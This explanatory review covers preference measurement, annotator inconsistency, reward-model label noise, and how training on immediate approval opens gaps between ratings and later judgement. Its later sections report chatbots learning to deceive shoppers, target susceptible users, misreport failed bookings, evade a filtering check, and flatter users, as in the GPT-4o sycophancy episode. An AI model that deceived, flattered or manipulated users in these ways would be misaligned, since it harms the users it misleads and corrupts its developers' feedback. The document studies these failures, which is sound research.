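A conflict between two channels, such as a choice and a verbal report, does not by itself show that a person has no settled preference. Better evidence is a change within one channel, when a person's answer shifts because the same question is repeated, reworded or asked in a different order. People can also give firm, repeatable answers to two questions and still contradict themselves, because they work out their preference differently for each question. Annotators' ratings of chatbot answers show both problems, but nobody has yet shown that removing the unstable ratings produces a better reward model.

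### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The classic demonstration uses gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets with almost the same average payoff, such as these:

| Bet | Possible outcomes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4, 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
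| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16, 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, participants saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If a single value determined both answers, anyone who chose the safe bet would also ask more for it. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the safe bet in 51% of pairs, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. They also rated the strength of their preferences on a four-point scale, and the average was about 3.1 whether or not their prices contradicted their choices, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

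Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A $4 prize that is nearly certain needs almost no adjustment, but a $16 prize on a long shot needs a large one. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this account. A bigger prize on the long shot raised its price relative to the safe bet's but had no effect on choices. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

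Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent, instead of recalling a value they already hold.

### Can noise explain the reversals?

Careless answers would also produce contradictions, but in a different pattern.

| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
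| 173 students, imaginary stakes, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students, imaginary stakes, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, real money, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple noise model with three unknowns, which are the probability p that a person truly prefers the safe bet, the error rate for choices and the error rate for prices. Each experiment provides enough data to solve for all three. Fitting the data would require p × (1 − p) to be between 0.27 and 0.32, but this product can never exceed 0.25, so no combination of error rates fits.

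The model assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. But a careless price for the long shot can be far too high, whereas nobody would ask much more than $4 for the safe bet. A noise model with pricing errors that are larger in one direction might therefore fit the data. It would have to assume that pricing pushes answers towards the long shot, though, which is the effect Lichtenstein and Slovic describe.

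### Firm answers that contradict each other

Repeating a question does not always resolve a disagreement between choices and prices. One participant in the real-money experiment chose three times between a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. He chose the safer bet all three times, but he also priced the long shot higher all three times, at 500, 650 and then 550 points, compared with 400 each time for the safer bet.

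In an interview afterwards, Lichtenstein showed him how he could lose points this way. He would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that for 401. He would end up with neither bet, as at the start, but with 149 fewer points. The student saw the problem but could not decide what to change. He thought a lower price for the long shot would be wrong, and he still expected to be happier playing the safe bet. The researchers interviewed eleven participants. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this "money pump", and two refused to change anything.

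The student explained his price by arithmetic. He had roughly a one in three chance of winning, and 550 is roughly a third of 1,600. He may therefore have had a settled preference for the safe bet, and pricing may have been a poor way to measure it. A learner deciding which bet to give him should use his choices, since he kept to them when pressed. But no single scoring function can reproduce both his choices and his prices, so a learner that pools them will get at least one wrong.

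### Annotators who defend the answer they rejected

Chatbot annotators' judgments also depend on what they are shown. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested annotators for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced what you chose with what you rejected. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After each of ten comparisons, the worker saw one answer on a new page, was told they had chosen it, and was asked why it was better. Four of the ten pages showed the answer the worker had rejected.

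The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. The remaining 182 justifications were of three kinds.

| What the justification matches | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's original choice | 69 | Praises details about Columbus that only the original choice contained |
| The swapped-in answer | 42 | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped-in answer contained |
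| Neither in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 69 justifications that match the original choice are the most useful to a learner. The workers who wrote them accepted the wrong answer as their own, but their comments described the one they had picked. A system that used these comments could detect that the labels were reversed.

It could not rely on this, however. Of the 111 comments specific enough to trace to one answer, 62% matched the original choice and 38% matched the swapped-in one. Language models classified the comments, with a manual check afterwards. They classified only comments from swapped trials, so the study does not estimate how often a comment from an unswapped trial would seem to match the rejected answer.

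The 42 justifications that match the swapped-in answer show that agreement between channels can also mislead. One worker chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", then praised the swapped-in answer as specific and accurate, although that answer contained factual errors. A system that treated the comment as confirming the displayed label would have increased its confidence estimate for a preference the worker had not expressed.

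A worker with a real preference could have forgotten which text was which, because Wu's page hid the other answer and gave no letter to identify the one on display. The 91% therefore doesn't prove that the workers had no preference when they chose. It also isn't an error rate for ordinary labels, because annotation platforms don't secretly swap people's answers.

### Noticing a swap without reporting it

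Some people also notice a swap and keep quiet. Wu cites *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), which tested 64 people in a laboratory. Participants chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs in one experiment and the more attractive of two faces in another. The computer swapped their choice in 8 of 30 trials while an eye tracker recorded their pupils, which widen with surprise.

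Participants reported 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps when they happened. After learning about the swaps, they tried to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet showing every pair. They correctly identified 83% of the unreported swaps for photographs but only 29% for faces. Across both experiments, they identified 65.5% of the unreported swaps, which Grassi and colleagues count as covert detection.

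Pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not the participant had reported the swap. In an earlier study, Pärnamets and colleagues found the same widening but attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues reply that the earlier study did not test people's memory of the swaps, and that their own participants often gave reasons for staying silent. Some assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten people who reported no swaps of photographs, nine said they had thought the mismatches were part of the experiment.

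The memory test is indirect, because a participant could work out afterwards which picture they would never have chosen. The pupil data are also sparse for the most important trials, the swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. For photographs, only 16 usable recordings came from these trials. Pupil size is also too weak a signal of affect to judge a single trial. It distinguished swapped from ordinary trials 65% of the time for photographs and 61% for faces, and it could not predict whether the person would report a swap.

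A worker who notices a swap but doesn't object leaves the same label as one who notices nothing, so Wu argues that covert detection makes no difference to training. But the remedy is different, because a worker who noticed still knows which answer they preferred, and a button for reporting mistakes could recover that preference. Nine of Wu's workers never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

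Asking people to justify a wrong label may also change what they want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that studies have found people can like a rejected option more right after a swap. Grassi and colleagues think such changes probably involve both a conscious change of mind and fading memory. Either way, a later answer that agrees with the swapped label is poor evidence of the original preference.

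### What unreliable labels do to a reward model

Wu also reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The damage barely showed on standard tests. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred, which doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are.

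The Bradley–Terry formula shows why this matters. At a score gap of 3, people pick the better answer 95% of the time. If someone reverses a random share s of the labels, the better answer's share of the picks becomes:

s + (1 − 2s) × 0.95

This stays above one half until s reaches 50%, so a learner with enough data still gets the order right, but it infers a much smaller gap. The table compares this calculation with the loss of accuracy in Wu's smaller model (86 million parameters).

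| Labels reversed | Inferred gap, if the true gap is 3 | Measured loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.8 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

In Wu's experiments, the average gap, or reward margin, halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and when 33% were wrong for a model with 2 billion parameters. Still larger reward models may tolerate more errors, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The dataset also contained some wrong labels before Wu added any.

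Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model choose the best. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the chosen answer improved on a random one, and at 50% it was no better. The corrupted models still gave their selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. Wu judged the selections with the uncorrupted reward model, so the experiment does not show how much worse people would have found them.

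Errors on close pairs did the most harm. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed the smaller model's preference in 40% of test pairs, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed it in only 23%. When Wu reversed half of all labels at random, the preference changed in 44% of test pairs, only slightly more than when the closest 30% were reversed.

This is worrying because people's preferences are probably least settled on close pairs. Grassi and colleagues found that participants reported fewer swaps when they were less confident in their choice. Wu's evidence on this point comes from language models acting as judges. Several were more likely to accept a false account of their earlier pick when that pick was weak.

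But the experiment probably overstates the harm from unsettled preferences. Someone with no preference between two answers picks at random, so their choice contradicts any given label only half the time. If people picked at random on the closest 30% of pairs, about 15% of all labels would be reversed, but Wu reversed all 30%. That many labels would be reversed only if something consistently pushed people towards the wrong answer.

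### Four kinds of answer

If some labels reflect no preference, a developer needs a way to find them. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose sorting annotators' responses into four categories. The examples in the table come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person gave different ratings to the same answer.

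| Category | What lies behind the answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real view, only a wish to complete the task | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view assembled on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
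| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly still forming | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The researchers found 44 cases in which a person rated the same answer twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

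This sample is small, and it cannot show how common each category is in ordinary data because Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent ratings. Each case is a pair of ratings, so three scores for one greeting can produce three of the 44 cases. The researchers had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they acknowledge that others might decide differently. They report that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes, but this partly follows from their method, since the type of content was one of their criteria for classification.

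Even the greeting has another possible explanation. An annotator might give a plain "Hi there!" a low score just after seeing a livelier chatbot and a high score just after seeing a rude one. The scores would then reflect a comparison that the data do not include.

### Testing by repetition, wording and order

Researchers can test consistency by giving people the same item again later. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two scores on a 100-point scale as consistent if they are no more than 15 points apart. An annotator's consistency is then the share of repeated items that meet this standard. Someone choosing at random between two answers would be consistent about 50% of the time.

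A wording test repeats a question in different words, and an order test swaps the positions of the two answers being compared. If the person's judgment changes with the wording or the order, they are probably constructing it on the spot or taking a shortcut.

The researchers did not run an order test, but they looked for wording effects in data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot. The researchers found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent.

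| Subject of both requests | Average harm ratings | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such large differences as signs of constructed preferences, but only the reactor pair gives good evidence that wording has a consistent effect. The two app requests had almost the same average rating, so many of the individual differences may be ordinary inconsistency that would also appear if people rated the same request twice. PluriHarms has no repeated requests to check this against, so a test of wording also needs to have people rate identical requests more than once.

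It is also debatable whether two requests are equivalent. For example, one of the app requests explicitly ruled out exploiting the weaknesses, and a careful rater might count that in its favour.

The simplest test is to repeat some items, which is cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that people are less likely to remember their answers. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank annotators precisely. If a person's true consistency is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

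These tests make a conflict between channels easier to interpret. Suppose an assistant asks Alice on several days, in several ways, what she would like for lunch, and she always takes cake. If she asks for toast about half the time, her remarks give little reason to doubt that she prefers cake. If she always asks for toast, she resembles the student with the two bets. Carelessness can't explain such stable answers, but temptation, politeness or a difference in what each situation brings to mind could explain the conflict. If instead both her remarks and her choices vary from day to day, she may have no settled preference between toast and cake, and a learner should not infer a strong one.

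### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdicts?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from the PluriHarms data flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, but their appendix supports a lower figure. They simulated panels of five annotators and compared the verdicts with those of panels drawn from all annotators. Panels drawn from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, about 11%, and panels drawn from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Only the sum of the two results, 28 requests, comes close to 18.6%.

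Both figures would probably be lower for everyday requests, because Li, Mire and colleagues selected borderline cases, aiming for 64% of the requests to come from the middle three of eleven harm levels. When opinion is almost evenly divided, a small change in the panel can reverse the majority.

The measure of inconsistency in this analysis is also questionable because it does not use repeated items. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as child harm, by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings, so someone who carefully separates mild from serious requests on the same theme can look inconsistent. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, but this does not show that their stricter judgments were better.

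The researchers say they have not tested whether filtering or reweighting annotators improves a reward model. Filtering could make the model worse if it removes people who are good at drawing fine distinctions.

### Would a better noise model be enough?

The main opposing view is that developers can already handle unstable answers. A reward model can include a reliability parameter for each annotator and a difficulty parameter for each item, and then give less weight to erratic ratings without anyone having to sort them into categories.

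Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this often works, and that the standard assumptions are reasonable when one answer is clearly better. They also agree that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. A 75% rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. But they argue that the four categories need different treatment, and that the errors in the harm ratings lean in one direction instead of cancelling out.

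The point about direction is the weaker part of the reply. If some annotators are consistently more lenient, a model can estimate a separate baseline for each annotator, as it can for people who give generous star ratings. The need for different treatment is harder to dismiss. A noise model can give the ratings of "Hello" almost no weight, but the developer would still be paying people to rate greetings, and the model wouldn't show that an ambiguous question needs rewriting.

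With one answer per item, neither a better noise model nor a set of categories can separate a weak preference from sensitivity to wording. Suppose one annotator picks A 75% of the time under either wording of a question, while a second always picks A under one wording and picks it half the time under the other. If both wordings are equally common, the basic model infers the same gap of 1.1 for each annotator. A richer model could tell them apart, but only if the developer had asked each of them repeatedly under both wordings.

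### What consistency tests miss

A person can pass every consistency test and still interpret the question differently from the developer. When the instructions say to choose the more "helpful" answer, one annotator may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each will give stable answers across changes in time, wording and order, because each has a real preference. A reward model trained on the second annotator's choices could learn to favor comforting answers even when users need instructions.

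Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and looking for items that groups of annotators interpret differently. Developers can also replace "helpful" with narrower questions, such as whether an answer is accurate and whether it is complete. Written comments may reveal differences in interpretation with less work. If an annotator repeatedly justifies high helpfulness ratings by saying that the answer was kind, the developer should change the instructions before concluding that the annotator cares little about accuracy.

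## When does disagreement show that the system is influencing the person?

Disagreement between channels suggests influence when it grows as a system trains or as a person uses it. A system that learns from one channel, such as thumbs-up ratings, raises those ratings, but the person's later judgement and behaviour may not change to match. A constant gap is weaker evidence, because a habit such as rating politely would also produce one. The clearest case is a shopping experiment in which buyers rated two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Evidence from chatbots in everyday use also suggests influence but has more possible explanations. Strong influence can also occur without disagreement, since people who fully accept a false belief may stay pleased with the chatbot that encouraged it.

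### Why training on one channel opens a gap

Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers immediately and judge them again a week later. The immediate rating depends on how much the answer turns out to help (its value) and on anything else that pleases people, such as flattery or a false promise (its appeal). The later judgement depends only on value. A developer who rewards high immediate ratings therefore rewards both value and appeal.

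Picking the highest-rated of 100 answers is a simple stand-in for training. If value and appeal follow bell curves, the later judgement of the selected answer differs from that of an average answer by:

change in later judgement = 2.5 × (1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

Here, s is how much appeal varies compared with value, and ρ is the correlation between appeal and value. The 2.5 is how many standard deviations the best of 100 lies above the average. The table gives the results in standard deviations of value.

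| How appeal relates to value | Immediate rating | Later judgement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies equally, unrelated | +3.5 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| Varies twice as much, unrelated | +5.6 | +1.1 | 4.5 |
| Varies twice as much, correlation −0.7 | +3.7 | −0.7 | 4.4 |

The gap widens in every row, but in the top two rows the person still gets better answers than before. The later judgement falls only in the bottom row, where appealing answers tend to be worse. This can happen when a chatbot can please a shopper by promising a feature the product lacks. A widening gap shows that some of the rise in ratings comes from appeal, but the developer has to check the later judgement to see whether people are worse off.

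Ratings can also rise without any influence on people, because selecting answers by their ratings favours those that were overrated by accident, as it does with videos in a feed. Having new people rate the selected answers helps to tell this error from flattery, since the accidental overrating disappears but flattering answers still please the new raters.

A gap between immediate and later ratings is much weaker evidence of influence if it stays the same size than if it grows. If immediate ratings average 4.2 and later ones 3.9 both before and after training, people may simply be polite in the moment. If the averages move to 4.6 and 3.6, the gap has grown from 0.3 to 1.0, and politeness alone no longer explains it. Comparing the system with a similar one that did not train on ratings improves the estimate. If the gap for that system also grew, by 0.2, only 0.5 of the 0.7 increase is likely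 to come from the training.

Several other causes can widen a gap, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Other cause | How it widens the gap | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty wears off | Early enthusiasm fades while habits continue | People who use a different system for just as long |
| The raters change | Pleased or annoyed users become likelier to respond | Answers from everyone, or from a random sample |
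| Real benefit, then regret | Good advice turns out badly through bad luck | Users of an honest system who face the same risks |

### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a test in which the later judgement has a factual basis. A shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. The score for buying a suitable product is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

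The researchers used a large language model to play the shoppers and give feedback. When they trained a small chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily through training while the shoppers' true score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, no product had 8K resolution, but the trained chatbot said that two of them did.

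They then trained another version on hindsight feedback, which the simulated shopper gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Satisfaction and the true score now rose together, and this chatbot told the shopper that none of the televisions met the requirement.

To see whether people would react the same way, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 online participants and randomly assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

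| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference of 0.05 in the initial ratings could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, so a developer who collected only those ratings could not have told the chatbots apart. After the outcome, the rating fell by 1.09 points for one chatbot and barely changed for the other. Initial ratings also did not correlate significantly with the true score among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they did among people who used the other chatbot.

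The rival explanations are weak here. Random assignment makes it unlikely that different kinds of people rated the two chatbots, and novelty had little time to fade in a single short session. Bad luck is also a poor explanation, because the chatbot had access to the product facts.

The experiment is still artificial. Participants received their requirements from the researchers and read answers prepared in advance. Buyers gave the second rating right after hearing whether the product was suitable, which made that one fact very prominent. The human study also compared two finished chatbots, so only the simulations show the gap widening during training.

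### Why hindsight removes the incentive

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will work out, and the chatbot's words shape that prediction. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic. With hindsight feedback, people rate the advice after seeing the outcome, so a false promise no longer earns a better rating.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model that isn't shown the conversation to simulate what happens after the decision. They argue that this works even if the simulation contains errors, because the chatbot cannot change the simulated outcome by what it tells the user. The chatbot can still learn something false about the world from the errors, but they don't reward it for misleading anyone.

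Training on hindsight feedback also helped a little outside shopping. On one set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on hindsight feedback 0.50 and the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43. The differences were smaller on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

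Judging a choice in hindsight works better for buying a television than for changing careers, because the results of a career change may take years to appear and have many causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for such chains of events. The system can also influence a person's later judgement. If a chatbot has convinced someone that their neighbours are spying on them, that person may see every later event as confirmation and rate the chatbot even more highly.

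### Training on approval from susceptible users

The shopping chatbot misled people in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could also produce a chatbot that misleads only the people who reward it for doing so. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

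| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | A booking that seemed to succeed, although the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
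| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the setting about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes. The chatbot learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background information, encouraged their harmful wishes, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the background information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

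Targeting of this kind barely affects averages. If the gap between immediate and later ratings widens by 2 points for the susceptible 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the average gap grows by only 0.04 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer would need about 10,000 users of each version to detect that reliably, and the result would not show whom the chatbot was harming. A developer has a better chance of noticing the problem by tracking the gap for each user, or for groups of users who receive different treatment.

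Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Using a check in training can therefore shift the problem to behavior that the check does not detect.

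Williams and colleagues chose how their simulated users would react, so the experiment shows what training does when some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many such users exist. They describe the advice setting as unrealistic because its users have a good experience whenever they take the harmful action. Approval in that setting is an honest report of a short-term benefit, and any regret would come later. They obtained similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback led chatbots to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

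### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user ratings had probably amplified the problem, since they can favour agreeable answers.

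Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

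By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training on thumbs ratings would probably raise at least those ratings, whether or not the answers improved. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that people's comparisons favoured the reward model trained on comparisons. The testers' impressions were more informative because nobody had trained the model to satisfy the testers.

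Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A user who asks about their own business plan has a personal reason to enjoy praise for it, while a paid annotator reading the same exchange does not.

The case is weaker evidence of a widening gap within individuals. The testers and the users were different people, and OpenAI's account gives no figures for thumbs ratings or for how the same users felt later. The new reward was introduced alongside other changes, including to memory and the use of fresher data, so the thumbs ratings may have caused only part of the effect. Some testers were concerned about tone and style, which users might reasonably have liked. Still, the sequence fits the mechanism, since results were strong on measures close to the training signal and poor elsewhere.

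OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

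In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. In October 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when there was good reason. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the flattery as bad as ever, although the journalist's five informal tests suggested otherwise.

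### Thumbs ratings in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has data on how users rate conversations that may be leading them astray. In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for three kinds of risk:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude supports false or doubtful beliefs, for example by agreeing that a government is plotting against the user.
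- **Value-judgement distortion:** the user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over important personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude has written.

One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" counts as agreement when the human chose "mild" or "severe".

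Severe risk of reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks of value judgement distortion and action distortion were rarer. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as actions based on a false belief or expressions of regret. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%, but none of value judgement distortion.

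Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of positive ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Well below average |
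| Action | Above average | Well below average |

The pattern for actions resembles the one in the shopping experiment. Users approved of conversations in which Claude took over personal decisions, but approval was low when the conversation showed that things had gone wrong. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote that they regretted it immediately or that the message "wasn't me".

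Part of this contrast follows from the method. The researchers used expressions of regret to identify cases of distorted value judgements or actions, and people who express regret are less likely to press thumbs-up. The low ratings therefore don't show that most people who have such conversations come to regret them. The evidence on value judgements comes only from the rated sample, because the larger sample contained no such cases.

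Reality distortion is the most troubling category for anyone who relies on disagreement as a warning. Most of the users who showed signs of it still held the belief, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Their ratings, words and actions agreed, so a learner that compared them would find no conflict. Only outside evidence about whether the belief is true could reveal the problem, as with any bias that channels share.

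Approval rates could also be higher because of who leaves ratings. If satisfied users are more grateful in personal conversations and leave ratings more often, approval will look higher there even if users are no more satisfied. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so topic alone is less likely to explain it. But users who seek reassurance may still rate differently from others discussing the same topic.

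Risky advice may also deserve a thumbs-up at the time. Someone who struggles to write to an estranged brother may benefit from a draft and regret sending it only because the brother reacts badly. The ratings cover whole conversations, and the data don't show how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a standard Anthropic preference model (also called a reward model) would favour the risky behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts that invited it, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were risky about as often as the answers overall, so training with this model would neither strongly encourage nor strongly discourage the behaviour on these prompts. Training on raw thumbs ratings might encourage it more, since those ratings were higher for risky conversations.

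In the rated sample, conversations with moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though they stayed below 10%. The increase also appeared within high-risk topics, so a shift in topics does not fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether Claude changed, its users changed or different users began leaving ratings.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

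A gap can also widen when the system stays the same. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to give it one of five fixed levels of warmth. The warmer versions were "relationship-seeking": they joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. The colder ones were "relationship-avoiding". Half the participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half UK policy.

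After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots had fallen and those of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. Attachment grew, however, as measured by how far participants agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Their agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer chatbots.

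Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from addiction research between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to continue). The two-selves model of online content similarly separates what people value from what keeps them watching. The researchers estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
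| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants, and liking fell for 41.1%. If these changes were unrelated, 28% of participants (0.682 × 0.411) would have wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The actual figure was 23.0%, so wanting and liking tended to move together. The overall percentage does not show that they diverged more often than chance would predict.

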